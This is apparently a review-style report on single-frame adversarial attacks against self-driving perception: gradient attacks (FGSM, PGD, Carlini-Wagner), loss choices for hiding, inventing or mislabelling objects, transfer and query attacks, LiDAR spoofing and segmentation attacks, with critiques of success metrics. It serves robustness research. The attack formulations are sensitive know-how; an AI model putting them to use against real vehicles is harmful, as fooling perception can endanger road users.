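# Single-frame adversarial attacks on the camera and LiDAR perception of autonomous vehicles

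## What is a static adversarial scenario?

A static adversarial scenario is a single camera image, a single LiDAR scan or a motionless scene that somebody has chosen or altered so that a self-driving car's perception module fails. The perception module is the software that turns camera images and LiDAR scans into a list of nearby objects or a labelled map of the scene. LiDAR is a sensor that fires laser pulses in many directions and measures distances by timing the echoes. Examples of static adversarial scenarios include a stop sign with a computed pattern stuck on it and a scan with a few hundred false points in it. Researchers build such scenarios partly because someone might attack a real vehicle this way, and partly because ordinary test driving seldom produces the inputs that make a perception model fail.

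The word "static" comes from work on vehicle testing. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, describe a driving scenario x as a combination of three sets, x = {S, I, B}. S is the fixed environment (road shape, signs, traffic lights), I is the initial state and the properties of the moving objects, and B is what those objects then do over time. The vehicle under test is a function F made of three modules in a row: perception locates the surrounding objects, planning picks a trajectory, and control carries it out. Generating dangerous scenarios then becomes an optimisation problem:

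θ̂ = arg max over θ of E[ g(F(x)) ], with x drawn from p_θ(x)

Here p_θ is a probability distribution over scenarios, θ represents the settings the tester can adjust, and g is a measure of risk, such as the collision rate. The tester looks for the settings that maximize the average risk to the vehicle across scenarios drawn from p_θ.

A static scenario is enough to test a model that reads one frame at a time. Planning and control respond to how other road users move, so testing them takes a dynamic scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car. The static work that Ding and colleagues review includes a search for vehicle positions that make a detector fail on the rendered image, an object shaped so that a LiDAR detector misses the car carrying it on its roof, and points added to a scan to disrupt its segmentation. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness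 of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also counts fog, rain, sensor noise and unfamiliar objects as static scenarios, with no attacker involved. This report uses a narrower definition, which requires that someone chose or altered the frame to cause a failure. It can include scenes made only by arranging ordinary objects.

Without B, testers cannot compute many of the usual risk measures, because these need speeds and a single frame contains none. Time-to-collision, for instance, is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes. Testers of static scenarios therefore replace g with the error in the boxes or labels, which they can compute from one frame. This error is sometimes a poor proxy for danger. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) evaluated five attacks that fooled the detector about 45% of the time on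 average, yet none made the vehicle run a stop sign at the common speeds for such roads.

### From one frame to a steering command

A camera frame enters the perception module as a grid of pixels. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, represents the output as a set of triples, each made up of a bounding box, a class such as "car", and a confidence score. The network initially proposes far more boxes than there are objects. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software filters them. The software first discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold, then applies non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicates among boxes that overlap heavily. An attacker can exploit the first step by pushing the correct box's score slightly below the threshold,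 without erasing every trace of the car. A semantic segmentation model produces no boxes and instead assigns a class to each pixel or LiDAR point.

A LiDAR frame is a point cloud, a list of 3D coordinates with one entry per recorded echo. Many networks work on regular grids, so the software must first convert the list. In a range view, the scan becomes an image with one row per laser beam and one column per direction. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse et al., 2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks, divides scans from the Waymo Open Dataset into 64 beams by about 2,651 directions, or roughly 170,000 cells. A bird's-eye view (BEV) places the same points on a map seen from above. BEV detectors differ in how they group the points beforehand (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026, *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*). Voxel-based models divide space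 into small 3D cells, while pillar-based models use vertical columns, which give a flat pseudo-image directly.

The number of LiDAR points on an object falls quickly with distance. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, in which an object has at most about 12,000 LiDAR points at 3 m and at most 100 at 80 m. A detector therefore has little data on a distant car, and an attacker needs to change correspondingly little of it.

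The boxes then go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame. Planning uses the tracks to predict where other road users are heading and choose a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Khan and colleagues stress that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct, so a perception error can ultimately affect braking.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

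A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Other attacks let the system detect the object but make it report the wrong class or position. Mislabelling is non-targeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as a speed limit sign in place of a stop sign. Khan and colleagues call misplacing "move-in, move-out" and define it as shifting the tracker's box away from its original position. The likely harm depends on the attack, since hiding a pedestrian can lead to a collision and a phantom car can cause needless braking.

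Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its architecture, weights and gradients, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge but may query the model repeatedly and observe its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on a substitute model and reuses it on the real one. Much of the literature calls both approaches "black-box", though Cao and colleagues point out that extensive querying is resource-intensive and easily raises alarms, while a transfer attack needs no queries. Khan and colleagues add a grey-box class for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights.

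These labels describe knowledge of the model, but an attacker may also need detailed knowledge of the sensor. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras and that LiDAR attacks tend to assume white-box access. Zhang and colleagues, however, class laser attacks on LiDAR as black-box, because the attacker can know nothing about the neural network and needs only the sensor's publicly available scan pattern.

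A digital attack edits recorded data. In Li and colleagues' formulation, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the model's loss L(f(x + δ), y) while keeping ‖δ‖_p < ε. Here f is the model, x the recorded data, y the correct answer, and ε the perturbation budget, which limits the size of δ as measured in a stated norm p. This is the scenario-generation formula reduced to one frame, with δ in place of θ, the perception model in place of the whole vehicle, and the loss in place of the risk.

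A physical attack changes the world in front of the sensor. Li and colleagues separate invasive attacks, which put a printed adversarial patch or painted texture on the object, from non-invasive ones, which use light from a projector, laser or flashlight at a distance. The LiDAR counterparts are adversarial objects, whose shapes are computed to mislead the model, and spoofing, which sends false laser echoes to the sensor. An attacker cannot adjust individual pixels in a physical scene, so a result obtained under a small ε does not necessarily hold on the road. Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed include real-world testing.

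### How a detector gets its score

Most accuracy measures begin with intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, or the equivalent ratio of volumes in 3D. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The scoring software compares each prediction with the ground truth, normally boxes drawn by human annotators, and accepts a match if the IoU exceeds a threshold. A matched prediction is a true positive (TP), an unmatched prediction is a false positive (FP), and an unmatched object is a false negative (FN).

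Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of predictions that are right. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more predicted boxes, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Average precision (AP) summarises that trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, ∫ p(r) dr from r = 0 to 1, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

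The IoU threshold can decide whether a prediction counts as correct. Suppose a car measures 4 m by 2 m from above and the predicted box is the right size but 1 m too far forward. The two boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 6/10 = 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the prediction counts as a correct detection. At 0.7, the value that Zhang and colleagues use, it counts as two errors, a false positive for the shifted box and a false negative for the car. For a lengthwise shift of d metres, the IoU is (4 − d)/(4 + d), so a threshold of 0.7 allows a shift of about 0.7 m. The sideways limit is half that, because the car is half as wide as it is long.

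An attack that shifts every box forward by a metre would therefore count as hiding every car in the scene, although the planner would still receive a list with all the cars in it. The same strictness that can overstate the success of hiding attacks can also understate that of appearing attacks. *ATLAS* counts a phantom as a success only if a predicted box overlaps the intended one with an IoU of at least 0.7, so a phantom car reported a metre off target does not count, even though the vehicle would still have to react to it.

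IoU matching penalises camera-based 3D detectors most, because they estimate depth poorly. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) proposes a more tolerant score that slides each box along the line of sight before comparing it with the ground truth. With a tolerance of 10% of the distance (5 m for a car 50 m away), the best camera detectors could outperform popular LiDAR detectors that clearly beat them under the usual rule. Many of their misses were evidently cars detected at the wrong depth. Such errors can still be dangerous, because 5 m can be the whole margin in a braking manoeuvre. Chandorkar and colleagues note that a box can also overlap well and still be shifted, wrongly scaled or turned, and they measure those errors separately.

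The nuScenes benchmark drops IoU for matching and uses the distance between box centres on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and averages AP over all four. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule partly because a pedestrian or bicycle covers so little ground that a small displacement brings the IoU to zero. The shifted car passes at 2 m and 4 m, fails at 0.5 m and lies exactly on the 1 m line. Accuracy of the box enters through a separate figure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives as:

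NDS = (1/10) · [ 5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, mTP)) ]

The sum runs over five average errors of the matched boxes: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). Half the score is therefore mAP and half is box quality, and an attack can lower one half much more than the other. When Li and colleagues ran an iterative white-box attack against FCOS3D, a camera-based detector, mAP fell by 87%, from 29.8 to 3.9, while NDS fell by about half, from 37.7 to 18.7. NDS fell less because its quality terms are calculated only from the few boxes that still matched an object.

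The standard measure for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is TP/(TP + FP + FN), counted over pixels or points for each class and then averaged over the classes. The average can hide a serious failure in one class. In a scheme with 19 classes, an attack that reduces the IoU for pedestrians from 0.8 to zero and barely affects the other classes lowers the mIoU by only about four percentage points.

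### Three measures called "attack success rate"

Attack papers usually headline a success rate, and at least three different quantities go by that name.

One measure of attack success is the share of lost detections. Li and colleagues compute it as (n₀ − n₁)/n₀, where n₀ is the number of vehicles detected in clean images and n₁ the number detected under attack. *SABER* (2025), a study of adversarial objects placed near vehicles, reports the same ratio at IoU thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which shows how the result depends on the threshold. The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 cars in clean data and 60 under attack. The attack's success rate is 25% relative to the clean detections. Relative to all 100 cars it is 40%, but half of those misses also occurred without the attack. Chandorkar and colleagues criticise existing studies for this inflation and exclude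 objects that the model had already missed. However, their own rule favours the attacker in another way, by counting a correct detection as a successful attack if its confidence is below 0.15.

Appearing attacks have no lost detections to count, so *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) measures them with a separate rate, the share of test images in which the detector reports additional false objects.

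Other studies measure success by the relative loss of mAP. *Fast Local Attack* (2020) defines its success rate as 1 − mAP_attack/mAP_clean. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR models, reports the complement, the percentage of mAP that remains. In one of its tests, a black-box attack cut the mAP of the SECOND detector from 70.43 to 52.51, a relative loss of about 25%. Additional false boxes also lower mAP, so this loss does not mean that the detector missed a quarter of the objects. *Attack Anything* (2024) applies one formula to mAP in its digital experiments and to the detection rate in its physical ones, and calls both results the attack success rate.

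AP and the share of lost detections can rank the same attacks in opposite order. Li and colleagues tested a patch and a painted camouflage on vehicles in CARLA, a driving simulator, against the YOLOv5 detector. The patch reduced AP more, from 99.1 to 37.2 (a 62% relative loss), compared with 49.5 (50%) for the camouflage. But the camouflage caused more lost detections, 91.5% against 74.7% for the patch. This is probably because AP takes into account boxes at all confidence scores, while the count of detected vehicles depends on one cut-off. A texture that pushes scores just below the cut-off can therefore cause many lost detections while leaving much of the AP intact. Li and colleagues conclude that camouflage is the less effective method overall. On another of the simulator's maps, with the same detector, the patch was stronger by both measures, with 86.5% of detections lost against 80.3%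 for the camouflage.

Physical experiments mostly report the share of video frames in which the attack succeeds. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) films the altered object and reports the share of frames in which the detector fails, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports the share in which no stop sign is detected. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the rate rises if the camera spends longer at a distance that favours the attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that such figures do not allow a fair comparison between patches.

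The rules for counting a frame vary as well. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses every frame as the denominator for hiding and appearing attacks, but for mislabelling it uses only the frames in which the detector recognised the object. It treats an object as hidden once its score drops below 0.25. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success on a small set of physical images, with a threshold of 0.806 for one of its two datasets. A box with a score of 0.7 would count as a successful attack at the 0.806 threshold but as a detection at 0.25.

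Cao and colleagues propose a stricter measure of attack success. They show images in which a patch reduced mAP almost to zero even though the detector still partly detected every person. The patch had split one box into several fragments or shrunk it until its IoU fell below 0.5. Under their "practical attack success rate", a pedestrian is hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true one, and an image counts as a success if it contains at least one hidden pedestrian. By this measure, their own attack reached at most 52% on detectors it had not been trained on. They argue that a vehicle would still slow down for a partly detected pedestrian, which is plausible, but the measure does not test braking. It also behaves oddly in crowds. If a neighbour's predicted box overlaps an undetected person even slightly, the attack on that person counts as a failure, while every additional pedestrian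 gives the attacker another chance to succeed on that image.

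## How does an attacker alter one image to fool an object detector?

Training a detector adjusts its weights to lower the loss L, a number that grows with the error in the predicted boxes and labels. A digital attack also uses gradients of L, but it keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change δ to the image x that raises L the most within the budget ε. Most studies measure δ in the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, each colour value of each pixel can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

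A small L∞ budget does not guarantee an invisible change. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared recent attacks on ordinary photographs. The attack with the smallest L∞ change, 7 steps, scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, while an attack with a budget of 10 steps scored 0.11. Papers also use ε inconsistently. In one of the attacks they tested, ε limits the change in each iteration of the search, not the total change, so two papers with the same ε may have allowed quite different amounts of change.

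### Three gradient attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

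Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a detector's score for a car were a linear function of 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 greyscale crop, with weights whose average size is 0.01. The attacker changes every input by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 5 of the 255 steps), always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0. The detector converts the raw score s, or logit, into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−s). A car with a logit of 1.5 has a confidence of 82%. After the attack, its logit is −0.5 and its confidence is 38%, so a detector with a threshold of 50% no longer reports the car. With four times as many pixels, weights of the same average size and the same change per pixel, the score would fall by 8.0.

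Random noise of the same size barely changes this score, because the contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker picks the direction of each change by coin toss, the typical shift is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what FGSM achieves. Real detectors show a similar contrast. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that adding random noise with a budget of 8/255 to photographs lowered the mAP of DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 42.1 to 39.9. A computed change with the same budget lowered it to 0.97.

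Treating the network as linear is only an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed neural networks' vulnerability to their almost linear behavior, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient computed at the original image may therefore become inaccurate well before the pixels have changed by ε.

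Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection that gives the method its name. It moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better solutions than PGD.

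That evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs. A detector's loss is the sum of terms for class, position and size, and *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes how one dominant term in a loss can push an attack in a poor direction. So PGD may need more care on a detector than the original results suggest.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) reverses the problem. FGSM and PGD look for the most damage within a fixed budget, while C&W looks for the smallest change that produces the error the attacker wants. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) formulates it as:

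minimise ‖δ‖_p + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0 )

Z_i is the logit for class i, and t is the class that the attacker wants the model to report. The term f is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the logit for t, and it reaches zero once the two are equal. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack fails if c is too small, because the optimiser barely changes the image, while too large a c changes the image more than necessary. A binary search finds the smallest c that works. The method writes each new pixel value as ½(tanh(w_i) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can vary w_i freely without producing an invalid image.

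In the linear example, changing each input by 0.015 brings the logit from 1.5 to zero. C&W would stop there, whereas FGSM uses the whole 0.02. Finding the smaller change takes far more computation. The original experiments ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image, compared with a single step for FGSM. Of the seven candidates tested for f, the best gave results three times as good as the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had mostly used.

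### What a detector adds to the problem

A classifier gives one answer per image, so the attacker only has to change that answer. A detector produces many overlapping boxes for each car, and non-maximum suppression normally keeps only the highest-scoring one. If an attack suppresses that box, the detector can keep another. For example, if 20 boxes cover a car and all score above the threshold, an attack that suppresses the best 19 still leaves one, and the detector reports the car. To hide the car, a single change to the image must therefore push the scores of all 20 boxes below the threshold.

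Winter and colleagues split a typical detection loss into three terms. The classification loss measures errors in the class, the localisation loss measures errors in a box's centre, width and height, and the objectness loss measures errors in o_i, the predicted probability that candidate box i contains any object at all:

L_obj = −Σ [ y_i log o_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − o_i) ]

The label y_i is 1 if the box really contains an object and 0 otherwise. The attacker can choose the kind of failure by replacing the labels. To hide objects, they set every y_i to 0 and minimise the loss, which pushes all the probabilities down. To invent objects, they set y_i to 1 for boxes over empty road and minimise the loss again. To mislabel an object, they replace its true class with their preferred one in the classification term. To misplace a car, they maximise the localisation term and leave the other two alone,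 so the car stays on the list but in the wrong position.

Other attacks exploit non-maximum suppression directly. Daedalus, described by Winter and colleagues, shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so the software finds no duplicates to delete and reports many densely packed false objects. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed candidate boxes, so that non-maximum suppression keeps them and deletes the accurate ones.

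TOG, an older set of attacks, has a variant for most of these aims. Winter and colleagues ran the variants against two implementations of YOLOv3, a widely used convolutional detector. TOG was written for one of the two.

| Aim of the TOG variant | mAP, TOG's own YOLOv3 | mAP, other YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Any error | 1.9 | 59.5 |
| Hiding | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Inventing | 37.1 | 68.2 |
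| Mislabelling as the second most likely class | 20.5 | 70.2 |
| Mislabelling as the least likely class | 16.4 | 69.7 |

The untargeted variant lowers mAP the most, probably because it can cause whichever error is easiest. The variant that makes the detector report nonexistent objects looks mild when judged by mAP, but mAP is a poor measure of this attack because the detector may still find the real objects among the false ones.

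Detection transformers such as DETR output a set of objects directly, so an attacker has no non-maximum suppression to exploit. They can do this because training matches each of a fixed number of learned queries to one object or to none. Before the model applies these queries, its encoder combines information from across the image. For each location, the encoder computes attention weights that determine how much every other location contributes.

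Jayasundara and colleagues attack those weights rather than the detections. They run the clean image through the model and record the attention at every location inside a detected box. They then define a corrupted version, such as one with equal weight on every location, and use PGD to alter the image so that the model's attention moves towards it. Ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 produced the fall in mAP from 42.1 to 0.97. AFOG, an earlier attack from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), optimises the detection loss instead. With the same budget and number of steps, it reduced mAP to 4.1.

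Size did not protect the models much. A detector with over a billion parameters fell from 62.1 to 11.6.

### When the stronger attack does less harm

Li and colleagues ran all three gradient attacks on two camera-based 3D detectors, FCOS3D and PGD-Det, using nuScenes driving data. (PGD-Det was originally called PGD, but it is unrelated to the attack of the same name.) They set the budget at ε = 5 and ran the iterated attack for ten steps. The full results are more puzzling than the FCOS3D results under PGD, which appeared earlier as an example of how mAP and NDS can diverge.

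| Attack | FCOS3D mAP | FCOS3D NDS | PGD-Det mAP | PGD-Det NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 37.7 | 31.7 | 39.3 |
| FGSM | 8.3 | 21.4 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| PGD | 3.9 | 18.7 | 19.6 | 31.4 |
| C&W | 2.6 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 8.3 |

On FCOS3D, the attacks rank as expected. On the PGD-Det detector, however, the iterated PGD attack left an mAP of 19.6, while a single FGSM step left 8.8. PGD had the same budget, so it could have reached the image that FGSM found, and a well-tuned search should have found one at least as harmful. Poor tuning is the most likely explanation. If the steps are too small, ten of them do not reach the edge of the budget. For example, with ε = 5 and steps of 0.2, a pixel can move only 2 units. Steps that are too large can make the search jump back and forth. Li and colleagues also found that the scores kept falling as they added iterations, which suggests that the attack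 had not converged.

The PGD attack makes PGD-Det look much more robust than it is. Under PGD, PGD-Det keeps 62% of its mAP and FCOS3D keeps 13%, but under C&W both keep about 9%. In any such test, an attack may fail only because the tester searched badly, even though a harmful image exists. A measured score under attack is therefore at best an upper limit on the score under the worst possible attack.

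Several checks can expose a weak attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- A larger budget does not increase success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images.

The first sign usually means the iterated search is stuck at a local optimum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a simple convergence test, doubling the number of iterations to see whether the result changes. It also advises against relying on FGSM alone, because its inventors never intended it as a strong test. The PGD-Det result fails the first check and probably the doubling test.

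Passing every check does not prove that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the five signs. The defence still failed against an attack that accounted for the randomness when estimating the gradient.

An anomaly like Li and colleagues' appears in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a YOLOv8 detector on stop signs. The detector's mAP was 95.1 under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, compared with 72.7 under FGSM and 70.5 under plain Gaussian noise. The comparison with noise may be unfair, since Gaussian noise has no strict limit per pixel. Auto-PGD did the most damage, as expected, when Chen and colleagues attacked the model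 that OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. At ranges up to 20 m, it caused an average error of 34.5 m, compared with 18.3 m for FGSM and 0.3 m for noise. They write that Auto-PGD's effect on stop signs "appears limited in this context". The checks above suggest that the stop-sign result reflects a fault in the attack rather than a strength of the detector.

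### Bird's-eye-view detectors

FCOS3D and PGD-Det predict 3D boxes from each camera image separately. Many newer systems first merge the images from all the cameras into one bird's-eye view (BEV), and studies disagree on whether this makes them easier to attack. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) used FGSM and PGD and concluded that BEV detectors are more accurate on clean images but less robust. It suggests this is because a BEV map covers all the space around the car, including a lot of empty space, so it contains redundant features that an attack can corrupt. This explanation is based on a visual inspection of the feature maps, which is suggestive at most.

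*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) compared two BEV detectors with FCOS3D and PGD-Det, choosing models with the same backbone (the network that extracts image features) and similar clean accuracy. The BEV models had no clear advantage against attacks with no particular aim. They did much better against attacks on the localisation term, where one of them, BEVDepth, had an NDS about 53% higher than PGD-Det's. Whether the BEV models are more robust therefore depends on which loss the attacker chooses, and a benchmark that tests only one kind of failure would not show this.

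More recent attacks on BEV models mainly put patterns on objects rather than changing every pixel. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) applies a computed texture to simulated vehicles. The texture lowered the detection score of BEVFormer-base from 0.618 to 0.191 and that of CVT, another BEV model, from 0.609 to 0.307.

### Attacks without the model's gradients

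All the strongest results so far assume white-box access. Winter and colleagues computed attacks on older detectors and applied them to others to measure how much of the effect transfers. The table gives the percentage of mAP that each detector lost. OSFD distorts the features a network extracts, while CAA and EBAD aim to cause mislabelling.

| Detector under attack | OSFD, from YOLOv3 | CAA, from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | EBAD, refined on YOLOv3 |
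|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 91.3 | 92.1 | 74.5 |
| DETR | 89.5 | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| YOLOX | 84.3 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| DINO | 27.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

DINO, a modern relative of DETR, was far more robust than the other detectors. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a gap between convolutional networks and transformers, but other detectors with transformers were still vulnerable. DETR, which has a transformer on top of a convolutional backbone, lost 89.5% to OSFD, and a version of Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone lost 85.5%. DINO has transformers in both places and is also the most accurate detector in the benchmark, so the experiment cannot separate the possible causes. DINO's loss rose to 40.2% when Winter and colleagues computed OSFD on the transformer version of Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is from the same family as DINO's.

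DINO's resistance is also weak evidence of robustness to an attacker with full access. Jayasundara and colleagues directly attacked a DINO model that had the same type of backbone and reduced its mAP from 56.8 to 1.4. The transfer attacks in their comparison, with twice the budget, reduced it only to between 42.3 and 50.7.

Attacks transfer better between similar models. A change that Jayasundara and colleagues computed on DETR cut the mAP of a smaller DINO from 49.2 to 12.2, compared with 4.2 for an attack computed on DINO itself. A change computed on DINO cut DETR's mAP to 12.4. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), whose tests included the KITTI driving dataset, found that attacks transfer between versions of DETR but have limited effect on the convolutional Faster R-CNN. An attacker who can guess the family of a car's detector therefore has a much better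 chance of fooling it, even without its weights.

Some attacks lose most of their effect when the software around the model changes. The TOG table shows that one image perturbation removed nearly all of one YOLOv3 implementation's mAP but only about a fifth of another's. AFOG reduced DETR's mAP to 13.2 in Winter and colleagues' test, but it had resized the images first. When they returned the altered images to their original size, mAP recovered to 66.6, compared with 80.3 without an attack. A vehicle's software may also resize or compress frames before detection, so white-box results rest on the assumption that the attacker knows both these steps and the network.

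Attackers who can query the model can also use score-based or decision-based attacks. A score-based attack tries small changes to the image and checks how they affect the model's confidence. SimBA, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues describe, picks a random direction, such as a single pixel, and takes a small step along it. If the confidence in the correct answer does not fall, it tries the opposite step. A decision-based attack does not need confidence scores. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) explains that the Boundary Attack starts with a heavily altered image that already fools the model, then gradually reduces the change while keeping the model fooled.

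*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that white-box attacks on image classifiers generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. An attacker cannot show a moving car that many versions of one frame, and would therefore realistically need a copy of the perception system to experiment on.

There is less evidence on query attacks against detectors than on transfer attacks. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) presents BlackCAtt, which works with or without confidence scores. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) use scores to choose the position and pattern of a patch, which they enlarge only when progress stalls. The patch suppressed detections strongly on two convolutional detectors and less so on YOLOS, a transformer. EBAD starts from substitute models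 and refines the change to the image using the loss of the model under attack. Its result in Jayasundara and colleagues' table is the closest thing to a direct comparison with white-box attacks. EBAD left DETR with an mAP of 34.9, whereas the white-box attack left 0.97 with a slightly smaller budget. However, EBAD optimises for mislabelling, which is not quite the same as lowering mAP.

Even transfer attacks take time to compute. On the graphics card that Winter and colleagues used, OSFD took 44 seconds per image, EBAD 17 and CAA 84, and a vehicle's camera captures many frames in that time. An attacker can avoid this delay with a universal change, which is computed once and added to every image. Phantom Sponges, the universal attack in their benchmark, reduced YOLOv3's mAP by only 16%, partly because it is designed to add false objects while preserving the real detections.

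An attacker who does not care whether the changes are visible can alter an image crudely, without gradients or queries. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, applied seven kinds of blur and a simulated lens distortion to nuScenes images. At moderate strengths, these changes severely degraded detection, even though the systems also had radar.

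## What changes when the target is a segmentation map?

Because a semantic segmentation model labels every pixel, it makes about 2.1 million decisions for each 2,048 × 1,024 image in Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes. An attacker who wants to ruin the whole map has to change most of them with a single perturbation δ. The obvious loss to maximise is the average over all N pixels:

L(x + δ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(x + δ)

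Here ℓ_i is the loss at pixel i, usually the cross-entropy −log p_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

The attacker cannot change each pixel's label independently. Each label depends on a receptive field, the region of the image that influences it, and these regions largely overlap (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*). A change that makes one label wrong may therefore make another right again. Early attacks handled this poorly, which led to a belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than image classifiers. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls that belief mistaken, because segmentation models proved just as vulnerable to later, stronger attacks.

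### The first attacks

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced dense adversary generation (DAG). It picks a wrong label for every pixel by shuffling the classes once per image, so that all road pixels might get the label "building". It then minimises

Σ [ f_correct(x + δ) − f_wrong(x + δ) ]

where f is the model's raw score for a class. The sum runs only over pixels that the model still labels correctly, and DAG updates this set at every step. In each of up to 200 steps, no pixel value changes by more than half a brightness level.

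On ordinary photographs, DAG reduced the mIoU of FCN-VGG, an early segmentation network, from 65.49 to 4.09. When Xie and colleagues randomly rearranged the values of the same perturbation, mIoU was 65.47, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its strength.

DAG is meant to stop once every pixel is mislabeled. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) notes that this rarely happens on Cityscapes, even after hundreds of iterations, and that the published code stops once 99% of pixels are mislabeled. The remaining 1% of a Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, enough to contain several pedestrians.

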